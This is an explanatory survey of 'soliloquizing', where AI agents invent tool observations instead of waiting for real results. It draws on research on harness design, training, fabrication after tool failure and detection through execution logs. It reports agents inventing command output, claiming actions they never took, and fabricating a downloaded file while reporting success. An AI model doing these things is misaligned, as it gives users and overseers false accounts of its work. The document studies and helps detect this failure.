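# Soliloquizing: when an AI agent writes its own observations instead of waiting for real ones

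## How an agent gets an observation, and how a model can invent one

Soliloquizing is a failure of AI agents in which a language model writes a guess at the result of an action instead of waiting for the real result, then carries on as though the guess were real. An agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through software tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and reads what they return. Talor Abramovich and colleagues coined the term in their 2025 paper on EnIGMA, an agent that solves security puzzles. Whether the failure can happen depends on which program writes which part of the text.

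### The loop and its authors

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that many later agents follow. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning in plain language, and then an action, which names a tool and gives it an input. The environment runs the action and sends back text, called the observation, and the model writes its next thought. A thought changes nothing outside the text, so it produces no observation. In one of the paper's set-ups, the environment was a small Wikipedia interface, where the action `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of an article.

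The model and the environment interact only through the harness, a program that gives the model its text, reads what the model writes, runs the action and pastes in the result. To the model, the whole run is one growing document. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on harness design, attributes the loop's value to pasting in the result, because an observation that contradicts what the agent expected can then enter the next thought and redirect the run. An invented observation is less likely to contradict the agent's expectations, because it comes from the same expectations it should test.

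Yao and colleagues found some early evidence that outside text matters. They hand-labelled 200 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages. Half the runs came from their agent and half from the same model reasoning without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the tool-less model's failures and none of the agent's. The model, PaLM-540B, has long since been overtaken, and the agent made many other mistakes. But any protection it had against invented facts depended on the observation lines actually coming from Wikipedia.

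### Two sources for the same line

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let sₜ be the state of the environment at step t (the files on a disk, for instance), aₜ the action, and hₜ the history, meaning all the actions and observations so far. In the formulation of Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, a true observation is a draw from the environment, given its state and the action:

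oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

An invented observation is a draw from the model's own distribution, where θ stands for the model's weights:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ(· | hₜ, aₜ)

Long and colleagues wrote the second formula, with a description of the environment added to the conditions, for models that simulate environments on purpose, but it applies equally well to a model that does so by accident. The two formulas differ in what is to the right of the bar. The environment's reply depends on the actual state, while the model has only the history, which contains whatever earlier lines revealed about that state. The history is sometimes enough to predict the reply, as with the output of `echo hello`, but it is not enough to predict the contents of an unopened file.

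The next history is (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) if the observation is real and (hₜ, aₜ, ôₜ₊₁) if the model invented it. In both cases, the model conditions its next thought on that history. Both observations are strings, and without a separate record from the harness, the text doesn't show whether an observation is real or invented.

A second, less visible consequence is that the state doesn't change, as it can when an action is really run. Long and colleagues give the example of deleting `report.txt`. The command may print nothing informative, but a later attempt to read the file should fail. If a model only writes that it deleted the file and invents the empty response, the file is still there. From that step on, the history doesn't match the disk, and every later action is based on that incorrect history.

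### Running past the action

A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time until it emits an end marker or something outside the model stops it. The prompt of a ReAct-style agent describes a document in which observations follow actions. The *create_react_agent* template in LangChain, a software library for building agents, lists the format line by line, including "Observation: the result of the action", and includes a note that the block can repeat. Yao and colleagues put complete worked examples into the prompt, observations included. Because training rewarded the model for continuing documents, the most likely next word after a finished action is "Observation", followed by a plausible result.

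Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in the company's course on agents, shows a model inventing an observation. The prompt gives Llama 4 Scout a weather tool and asks about the weather in London. In a single generation, the model writes a correct tool call, an observation reporting 12°C and partly cloudy skies, and a final answer that repeats the observation, though no tool has run. It does this even though the prompt describes the observation as "the source of truth". When the lesson repeats the request with an instruction to stop at the string "Observation:", the output ends after the tool call. The harness code then runs the function and inserts its result, which the model uses to answer.

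The function in the lesson is a dummy that returns "sunny with low temperatures" whatever the weather. That result still counts as a real observation in the sense used here, because the tool returned it. Whether an observation is real or invented depends on where the text came from, so a model's guess is invented even if it turns out to be correct.

Suppose a user asks an agent how many rows `orders.csv` has. The file has 8,417 rows and no header line, and the agent has not opened it. The model writes the thought that it should count the lines, then the action `wc -l orders.csv`, a standard command for counting them.

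If the harness is set to stop the model at "Observation:", it runs the command, appends the output `8417 orders.csv`, and returns the document to the model, which reports 8,417.

Without the halt, the model keeps writing. It produces `Observation: 1000 orders.csv`, then a thought that it now knows the answer, then the answer, 1,000 rows. If the harness looks for a final answer first, it finds one and ends the run without executing the command, and the user sees the right command, output in the right format, and a wrong number. If the harness extracts the first action and discards everything after it, the run recovers. A carelessly written harness might run the command but keep all of the model's text, so that the document contains two row counts and no label to show which came from the disk.

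### What normally prevents it

The harness in these examples stops generation when the model produces a particular string, called a stop sequence. LangChain's ReAct agent uses one by default, for the stated purpose of avoiding hallucinated text, and developers can turn it off for models that do not support stop sequences. LangChain's documentation now describes this agent as older and unsuited to production, and refers developers to a newer function.

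A stop sequence works only if the string appears in the model's output in the expected form. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) reports a case where this went wrong. The agent searches past jobs, internal wiki pages and other sources to help engineers at the chip maker Infineon work out why a device has failed. With the standard LangChain prompt, Mixtral behaved correctly, but the LLaMA3 models did not stop at the keyword "Observation", which broke the loop. Dobrovsky and colleagues say this was "probably due to tokenization differences". Models split text into tokens in different ways, so a stop rule that works with one model may fail with another.

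That cause is their guess, though a reasonable one. They ran their models at temperature zero, which always takes the most likely token, so unlucky sampling is not a good alternative explanation. A GitHub user who reported a similar overrun with Llama 3 suspected that the serving software had replaced the model's default end marker with the custom stop string instead of watching for both. That would explain why a model writes past the end of its turn, but not why it writes the stop string and keeps going. Dobrovsky and colleagues got around their problem by adding a prompt variant with the keyword "Response" and switching stop sequences according to the model. The same prompt worked with Mixtral and failed with LLaMA3, so the failure depends on the combination of model and harness rather than the model alone.

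The parser, the part of the harness that extracts an action from the model's text, can also guard against invented observations. *ReAct*-style parsers tend to accept loosely formatted output, but a parser can be stricter. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a planning system whose parser accepts only a single line naming one action from a fixed menu. It treats any other output as no action, which would include a valid action followed by an invented result. The system then samples once more at temperature zero and, if that also fails, takes a harmless default action. The drawback is that some steps go to the default action, and the designers log how often. The system also rebuilds the prompt from scratch at every step, so stray text from one step cannot reach the next.

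Structured tool calling keeps observations separate from the model's own text. The model emits a call in a formal syntax, and the result comes back through a channel that the model does not write to. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) states the rule that if the model's action invokes a tool, the environment executes it and returns the result, and otherwise the observation is empty. AWS's *Observation*, a reference page for Amazon's agent service, describes a commercial version in which the observation is a record of its own type, with a field for the string that the invoked interface returned. A model can still type something that looks like output into its own message, and later steps can read it, but the harness will not treat it as a tool's reply, and an auditor who reads the records will not mistake it for one.

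This also requires the model and the parser to use the same call syntax. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training agents, Verma (2026) warns that a model trained on one syntax and served behind a parser for another will produce sensible-looking calls that the server cannot turn into actions. No tool runs, so the model has no result to read.

### What training teaches about observations

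The design of the harness determines whether it blocks an invented observation, but training has some influence on how readily, and how well, a model writes one. Agents are often trained on traces, which are records of past runs containing the model's text, the actions and the returned results. The developer has to choose which tokens in the traces the model should learn to produce.

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, training them to produce everything in those runs, including the observations. Common practice since then is to mask the observations, so that the model can read them as context but they contribute nothing to the training loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, explains that without the mask, training would teach the model to predict the rows a database returns, when it should learn how and when to look them up. Verma warns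 that training on tool outputs teaches a model to "hallucinate the environment", inventing prices and confirmation pages, while the loss curve falls smoothly and the damage doesn't show. The mask is easy to get wrong, and Verma recommends checking before each training run that every tool result has a weight of zero.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, each with and without masking the observations, on 50,000 terminal runs. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens in these runs. They then gave every version the same reinforcement learning and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. On a single attempt, the smaller model solved 7.2% of the tasks without masking and 5.6% with it. The larger model did slightly worse without masking on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with sixteen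 tries (27.0% against 23.6%). Their explanation for the gains is that predicting what a command will do helps a model choose commands.

This weighs against Verma's warning, but the two address slightly different questions. Zhang and colleagues note that deployed agents never generate observations. That is true when the harness works, but not in the LLaMA3 case. Their scores measure solved tasks, so they don't show whether an unmasked model would invent more output when nothing stops it. Zhang and colleagues also found that masked training left models worse than the original at predicting terminal output, so a masked model may guess just as often but less accurately.

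### Simulating the environment on purpose

Some developers deliberately build models that invent observations. A language world model predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, as in the formula for ôₜ₊₁. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two such models on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other environments. The usual roles are reversed, so the user's messages contain the agent's actions and the model's messages contain the observations. In the terminal version, the opening of the prompt describes the model as a terminal simulator.

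The team's benchmark compares predictions with what the real environment returned in 2,170 cases. The larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, narrowly the best of those tested in mid-2026. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored. Scores were lowest for simulated web searches, where the best was 37.82. The models tested were either trained at length for this task or among the strongest general models of the time, so an agent that starts simulating by accident probably won't do much better.

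The benchmark requires an exact match for output that the history determines. For files that existed before the run began, the simulator's output needs only the right format and plausible content, because the simulator cannot determine what was in them. The row count of `orders.csv` falls under this second rule, so a simulator that answered 1,000 could get full marks, even though an agent that gave the same answer would have misled its user. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) addresses the same limit in training. Real observations are full of identifiers, product names and random strings that no model could predict, so the paper adjusts the loss to avoid wasting training effort on them.

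The closest parallel to soliloquizing comes from security research. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, the flag. Many of these systems are unavailable after the competition ends, so researchers can't record training runs on them. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used 6,188 published write-ups of solved challenges. One copy of a language model played the contestant and issued commands, and another played the Bash terminal and made up the output. The contestant saw only the challenge, while the terminal had the write-up and the flag and could give hints when the contestant got stuck.

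Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "unrealistic command outputs" when there is no real machine to check against. They kept only runs that recovered the correct flag, stuck to one command per turn and followed the terminal's format, and they used another model to check each run against its write-up. A soliloquizing agent has no write-up to draw on, nobody filters its output, and the reader of its trace isn't told that the terminal is imaginary. Zhuo and colleagues also used the simulation only for training. They tested the models trained on 9,464 of these runs in a real Bash terminal, and the best of them, built on Qwen3-32B, raised its average success rate across three CTF benchmarks from 20.3% to 33.4%.

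## What the EnIGMA authors named, and how it differs from similar failures

Abramovich and colleagues gave EnIGMA, their CTF agent, interactive tools that let it keep a program such as a debugger open and send it one command after another. They tested the agent on 390 challenges from four benchmarks. In their abstract, they describe soliloquizing as a new phenomenon, which they found while analysing data leakage (the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data).

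*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 papers on agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, gives a second account. It describes soliloquizing as the agent fabricating lines of tool output without issuing a tool call, and adds that solve rates cannot detect it. A CTF task scores 1 if the agent submits the right flag and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent got its answer. By that measure, EnIGMA solved 13.5% of the 200 competition problems in NYU CTF Bench, more than three times the previous best. The interactive tools accounted for a gain of 2.1%, and worked examples in the prompt for 6.2%.

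Neither the abstract nor the survey reports how Abramovich and colleagues recognised soliloquizing in their traces, how many runs contained it, or which models did it most.

The survey puts soliloquizing under "hallucination control", next to a system called STRIATUM-CTF that rejects malformed or nonexistent commands before they run. The grouping is a little misleading, because a validator can catch a malformed command by inspecting it but has nothing to inspect when a model skips the command and writes a result.

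### A working definition

The abstract and the survey differ on one detail. The abstract's soliloquizing model does not interact with the environment, while the survey's issues no tool call. In the London weather example, the model did write a correct call, then invented the reply before the harness could run anything. That is soliloquizing on the abstract's wording and arguably not on the survey's. It seems better to define the failure by where the text came from. A passage then counts as soliloquizing if it meets three conditions:

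- It has the form of an observation, so that a later step could read it as a tool's result.
- The acting model wrote it.
- No interaction with the environment produced it.

The definition excludes a closing message to the user such as "I ran the tests and they pass", which may be false but does not imitate a tool's output. It also excludes sample observations that a developer puts into a prompt, because the acting model did not write them. It does not cover the imaginary terminal in *Cyber-Zero* either, because the copy of the model playing the contestant waited for the terminal's replies. Finally, it excludes lines of real output that an agent copies into its reasoning, as agents often do, because an earlier interaction produced them.

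Soliloquizing is harder to distinguish from a prediction that the model later treats as fact. Suppose that, before running `wc -l orders.csv`, the model writes that it expects about 1,000 lines. This prediction is useful if the model then compares it with the real count. But if the model writes three steps later that the file has 1,000 lines, without having run the command, it does the same damage as an invented observation. This falls outside the definition because nothing in the trace looks like tool output, so a count of invented observations would miss it.

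An invented output counts as soliloquizing even if it happens to be correct. An agent that guesses well can soliloquize often and still score well, so wrong answers are a poor proxy for the behavior.

The model may also invent an output and then receive the real one, as with the careless harness in the row-count example. The invented lines still meet all three conditions, even though the survey's wording would exclude them. Whether the model wrote an observation is separate from whether later steps relied on it. If the harness deletes the invented text before the next step, the model has soliloquized without affecting the run. If both versions stay in the history and differ, the next few steps may show which one the model used.

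The definition doesn't fit well when an agent invents a file that is later read as real. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks in environments with faults such as broken or missing tools. In one example, an agent that should have downloaded a file made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. If the agent or a colleague later opens that file, the tool returns a real observation of invented text. All the output in the trace then comes from the environment, so a reader has to check where the file came from to find the fabrication.

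### When the tool ran but returned nothing useful

In the best-measured failure similar to soliloquizing, the model first makes a real tool call. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items around fictional company systems, such as a bank's accounts or a warehouse's stock. Each item asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool, which always returns something unusable, however often the model retries. For example, a request for an account balance might return the status "ok" and the value `#Zx!!`.

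A judge model then labels the response an honest report if it says the lookup failed, a fabrication if it states a balance without a warning, or an unfaithful refusal if it withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy. Sethi and colleagues call the last two dishonest. Their main analysis covers the 688 items where the tool was described as providing the requested value, because on the others a model could truthfully answer that the tool did not provide it.

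With a typical deployment prompt, which tells the model to base its answer on the returned value, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The rate depended far more on how the tool failed. Under the deployment prompt, no responses were dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error, but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value redacted.

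Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication when a model invents a balance of $4,182.30, and also when it reports that the balance is `#Zx!!`. The second answer is bad, but its content came from the tool, so it is less like soliloquizing than the first. The reported rates combine the two. Most of the results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a model from the same family, and the team checked its labels on 30 items. Three other models showed an effect in the same direction.

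Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% with a short instruction to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before answering. Telling the model to check the result, without naming a failure state, left the rate at 4.51% when that instruction replaced the original one and 6.54% when it was added to it. They conclude that the model needed an approved alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited specified what a model should do when a tool fails, and adding the status line to the prompts of three of them reduced dishonesty in each.

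This fix probably wouldn't help much with soliloquizing. It asks the model to judge what the tool returned, and a model that has written its own clean observation would see a usable value and write OK. The model also wouldn't get the explicit error that worked so well, because a call that never ran can't return one.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied longer tasks, where agents could look for another way to get the answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 faulted runs, the share that ended in a confidently wrong or unsupported answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The most dangerous fault was partial data, where a tool returned a plausible fragment as if it were complete, and 38.3% of those runs ended in such an answer.

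In one such run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because it had received only half of the rows and added those up correctly. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of the runs where the fault occurred. Even when a fault persisted and agents retried a visibly failing call three or more times, they fabricated in only 7.0% of runs.

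Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the tool's reply affected how often agents fabricated by changing only the reply and keeping the task and the point of failure fixed. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

The revenue figure error is almost the reverse of soliloquizing. The agent received a real observation and did the arithmetic correctly, but it was wrong to trust the data. An agent that soliloquizes has only an observation it wrote itself. In both failures, the model then reads a plausible result and has no reason in the text to doubt it.

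The remedies follow the same division. A second model that monitored the agent, together with code that compared the agent's answer with the tool outputs, cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data. A sum of real rows passes a check against those rows. An invented row count should be easier to catch, provided the code compares it with the harness's record of tool outputs and not with the model's text. A prompt telling agents never to fabricate reduced the overall rate to 13.7% but did not lower it on partial data. When the agents had to act without reasoning first, the overall rate rose to 25.6%, so some of the protection came from the model noting in its reasoning that a result looked incomplete.

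The two studies' findings on explicit errors seem to conflict. Sethi and colleagues saw no dishonesty after explicit errors, while Kaynar and colleagues saw fabrication in 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. In the single-tool test, a model that reads an error has no other source to try, but in the longer tasks it can try another source and return a wrong answer, which counts as fabrication.

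### False reports and premature actions

Fabricated tool use, in which a model reports tool output that does not exist, is closer to soliloquizing. In 2025 Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses the term "execution hallucinations" for false claims of having completed steps. Its explanations include poor tool documentation, tools that have changed since training, and models that do not detect that a task is unsolvable.

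A false report usually goes to the user and describes what the agent has already done, whereas a soliloquized observation appears in the middle of the run, and its first reader is the model that wrote it. A soliloquized observation can lead to a false report. For example, after inventing the output `1000 orders.csv`, an agent may tell its user that it counted the lines and found 1,000. That report is false, but it agrees with everything in the agent's history. A model can also make the same claim without first inventing an observation, in which case its history shows that no count took place. An auditor who has only the final message cannot tell these cases apart.

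Rogue actions resemble soliloquizing because the agent also doesn't wait for a reply. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,018 traces of agents repairing software and found that agents sometimes issued several dependent actions in one step, assuming that each had worked before issuing the next. For example, an agent might edit a file, run the tests and commit the change all at once. Issuing several actions together is harmless when they are independent, as when an agent reads three files, but it is a fault when the agent chooses an action that should depend on a result that doesn't exist yet.

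The notation from the previous section shows how close this is to soliloquizing. Leaving out the thoughts, an agent that waits chooses its next action from

p_θ(· | hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

A rogue action is sampled from p_θ(· | hₜ, aₜ), with no observation of what aₜ did, while a soliloquizing model samples its next action from p_θ(· | hₜ, aₜ, ôₜ₊₁), where ôₜ₊₁ is an observation it invented. In both cases the model relies on its own expectations, but the soliloquizing model writes them down as if they were the action's result. The harness may execute every rogue action and so change files, perhaps wrongly, but it may never run an action whose result the model imagined.

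Cuadron and colleagues treat rogue actions as one sign of overthinking, which they define as relying on internal reasoning in place of feedback. Another sign is premature disengagement, in which the model ends a task because it has predicted the outcome. The run in which the agent reported 1,000 rows without counting them would come close to that. Reasoning models had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as other models. This doesn't show that they also soliloquize more, because the score is a single 0-to-10 rating that combines all the signs, and an invented observation is not one of them.

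### Where it fits among agent hallucinations

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent hallucinations into actions unfaithful to the task instructions, to the interaction history, or to the agent's observations of the environment. Soliloquizing best fits the last category, which includes assuming a state that the environment never reached.

The fit is loose, however. In the benchmark's leading example, an agent has to send a password notice to a user called Mark. Its attempt to open Mark's chat fails, and the screen still shows a conversation with Mike. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's information to Mike. This agent disregarded a real observation, whereas a soliloquizing agent has none and invents one, so the invented line is unfaithful to the environment itself. If the prompt told the model to wait for results, the line also breaks the task instructions.

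The taxonomy in *MIRAGE-Bench* classifies actions, and it is harder to apply to those that follow an invented observation. The benchmark freezes a run just before a likely error, asks the model for its next action, and has a judge model compare that action with the surrounding context. Once the context contains an invented observation, an action based on that observation is faithful to the context. The judge could then pass every later step of the run, because the context it checks against includes the error.

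Zhang, Sun and colleagues also treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, those that lead to a failed or unwanted outcome. An invented output that happens to be correct doesn't fit that scheme, because an agent that guesses the right number of rows has fabricated its evidence but still given the user a true answer.

### Hallucination or deception

"Hallucination" is easier to justify because it implies nothing about what the model intended. The text only has to depart from the source it should reflect, and a record of which commands ran is enough to show that an invented observation does. The word fits as long as it isn't also taken to mean that the content is false.

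Soliloquizing counts as deception only if the model in some sense represents that it has no result and still presents one in a way that would mislead someone. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy because a model that states a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but not lying. It reports that most leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness, yet many lied under pressure, and larger models were more accurate without being more honest.

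Sethi and colleagues' label "dishonest" does not meet this standard, and it does not need to, because they apply it to what a response contains without testing what the model believed. Their results count somewhat against a motive to conceal. The model invented values for redacted fields but not after server errors, and a model trying to hide failure would have as much reason to invent them in both cases. The invented download looks more like an attempt to mislead, because the agent made a substitute for the missing file, put it where the user would look and reported success. Even so, a model that has learned how download tasks usually end could take the same steps without intending to mislead anyone.

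Written reasoning can help show why a model fabricated a result. Halstead and Westover, in a post on OpenAI's o3-mini, note that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done something beyond its abilities, the cause could be hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception. When they asked o3-mini to carry out a difficult algorithm exactly as written, its reasoning often revealed intentional deception. In soliloquizing, a thought such as "I can't run this, so I'll write something plausible" just before the invented output would be strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a thought would prove little, since a model that simply runs past the end of its action may write no thought about it.

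Stated reasons can also mislead. In a case study in *why did my model do that*, a model gave many motives for its tool calls at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behaviour most, although ethics was not the motive it cited most often. A researcher could likewise test soliloquizing by giving the model the same task in every run, but telling it in half of them that someone will compare its answer with a log of executed commands. If the model invented fewer observations only in those runs, that would be some evidence of deception, though the warning might also remind the model to use its tools. A second control that reminds the model to run every command, without mentioning a check, would help separate the two explanations.

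## How invented observations are detected and counted

Checking a log of executed commands is the most direct way to find an invented observation, because the harness writes the log and the model normally cannot add to it.

### Comparing the text with the log

The basic test is to check each result that the model's text attributes to a tool against the calls and outputs in the log. If there is no matching call and output, the model invented the result. The line `Observation: 1000 orders.csv` fails because the harness never ran `wc -l`.

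*How do you know an LLM actually used its tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple test that searches a model's answers for phrases such as "I searched" and checks them against the actual tool calls. When Qwen3 had no tools available, it claimed to have one called `get_stock_price` and gave a specific dollar price for Apple's shares. The post reports only 6 to 14 trials per condition, so it is more useful as an illustration of the test than as a measurement of any model.

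Reading an agent's text is a poor substitute for checking its tool records. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, had three people mark 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91. On 18 runs, the majority disagreed with a program that checked the tool records. Replaying the tools supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but had described a plausible result. The annotators had only a description of each task to compare the answers with, but users often have little more than that.

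Asking the model whether an observation was real doesn't settle the question either. In *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports the opposite error, in which a model made real searches and later denied making them.

The comparison also can't be a plain text search, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. Kaynar and colleagues' checker therefore recomputes sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows before rejecting an answer whose main values are missing from the outputs. An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

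Gurram tested a cruder check that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no observation. It raised many false alarms, partly because it picked up list numbering and parts of dates. It also missed agents that had called no tool, since there was no observation to compare with their answers. To catch soliloquizing, a checker should fail any answer that reports a tool result when the log is empty.

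### Responses, runs and tasks

Suppose a model invents an observation at a fraction q of its steps, independently each time. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 1% and 50 steps per run, about 40% of runs are affected. If a researcher runs each task three times and counts the tasks with at least one affected run, the figure for the same model rises to about 78%.

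Real errors tend to cluster, so this formula is only a rough guide. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 coding-agent runs for hallucinated tool calls, which rest on wrong assumptions about the environment, and found at least one in 43.9% of runs. Affected runs averaged 5.3 such calls when they failed and 3.1 when they succeeded. These are bad calls rather than invented results, so 43.9% is not a rate of soliloquizing, but the averages show how much a count of affected runs can leave out.

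The measured rate also depends on which runs are counted. Sethi and colleagues forced a tool call in every test item, so their rate covers only responses to a failed tool. Kaynar and colleagues divided by all 2,100 runs in which they had set up a fault, including 118 where the agent never made the call that would have triggered it, which probably lowers their rates a little. Neither denominator suits soliloquizing, because the agent invents an observation when no call has run.

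### Gurram's count of thirteen models

Gurram measured fabricated tool use in thirteen models on tasks with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. All the models ran in the same ReAct-style harness. Most of the tools always return the same output for the same input, so a program can recompute what an agent should have seen. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls to those tools, the simulator reproduced every observation.

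A program called a validator, which contains no language model, judged the runs. It works out the required calls from the user's request, then checks which tools ran, with which parameters, and what state they left behind, such as whether an appointment exists. It also checks whether the right tool output supports each value in the answer. It can't rely on the benchmark's stored answer key, because the key contradicted the request in 360 of 945 checkable tasks.

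A separate rule marks a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer asserts an action or result that needed a tool, such as "Your appointment is booked." Empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of intent, such as "I will book the appointment," don't count.

The rates come from an experiment on a different question, in which the harness changed one argument of the agent's first tool call, such as London to Manchester. This change has a limited effect on the rates because the harness has nothing to change in a run without a tool call. The validator has its own, slightly different code for fabrication, which Gurram applied to seven models with and without the altered argument. The code marked about 51% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs and 12% of GPT-4o-mini's in both conditions, but DeepSeek-V3's share rose from 8.2% to 12.6% with the altered argument.

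| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule | Fabricated, by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
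| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule's fabrication rates range from 0% to 42.5%. To test the rule, Gurram had GPT-4.1-mini judge all 734 runs without a tool call. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's flags (precision), but the rule caught only 66.3% of the runs the judge flagged (recall). If the judge is right, the rule's rates are lower bounds. The two methods' rates differ by 27 points on Gemini-2.0-Flash but not at all on GPT-4o-mini, and the methods disagree about which model fabricates most.

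No human has labelled these runs for fabrication, so the judge's accuracy is unconfirmed. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed closely with the first (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But both judges are among the thirteen models tested, and Gurram's annotators also agreed closely while missing agents that ran no tool. How closely judges agree depends heavily on the question. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into types of behaviour, kappa was 0.58, but it rose to 0.91 when the models graded the same runs' final answers against known correct ones. Judging whether an answer asserts a result is fairly simple, so the judge's figures are probably usable, but provisional.

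The 42.5% at the top of the range also can't be rechecked against a full log, because only the final answers and step counts survive for the four open-weight models (Hermes and the three Qwens). The highest rate that can be rechecked this way is Gemini-2.0-Flash's 38.5%.

The table also shows that the fabrication rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated over all runs or only over runs without a tool call. By the judge's count, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini fabricated in almost the same share of all runs. But GPT-4.1-mini nearly always called a tool, and it fabricated in 28 of the 30 runs where it didn't. GPT-4o-mini skipped the tool in 120 runs and fabricated in 29 of them. An engineer choosing between the two would want both rates.

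### Why the tools did not run

The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same completion, the text it produces before the harness takes over. The harness set no stop sequence and its parser looked for a final answer first, so the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action, as one of the harnesses in the row-count example did.

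This explains why no tool ran, but not everything the model wrote next. The judge found fabrication in 272 of the 469 runs, or 58%. Final answers in the rest included placeholders and refusals. So the harness makes fabrication possible, and models differ in how often they make up a result when no tool runs.

Changing the interface made a large difference for Qwen2.5-14B, the one model that Gurram compared in this way. It made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, the structured format that keeps calls and results apart. Gurram gives no fabrication rate for native function calling, but a run counts as fabricated only if it has no tool call, so the rate could be at most 6.5%. In the original harness it was 17% by the rule or 26% by the judge. The rates in the table therefore describe particular models in one rather permissive harness. Gurram also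 suggests two other remedies, a stop sequence after the action and a parser that rejects any final answer following an unexecuted action.

Simulated tools could also distort the rates. In a pilot, Gurram had four OpenAI models each do 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The difference fell within the margin of 10 percentage points that Gurram had set in advance, though that margin is wide for rates this low. For GPT-4.1 alone, the pilot could not rule out a difference larger than the margin. That model fabricated 8.8 points less with real tools, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 17.2 points. Most disagreements between paired runs came from whether the model called a tool at all, which it decided before either kind of tool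 could return anything. The pilot used different tasks from the main study, so it is only modest evidence that simulated tools did not distort the main study's rates.

### How much of this is soliloquizing

Gurram's rule is based on the final answer, but a model soliloquizes only if it writes something in the form of an observation. A model that writes `wc -l orders.csv` and then "The file has 1,000 rows" counts as fabricating under the rule, even if it wrote no invented output line in between. Some of the counted runs may therefore contain no soliloquizing.

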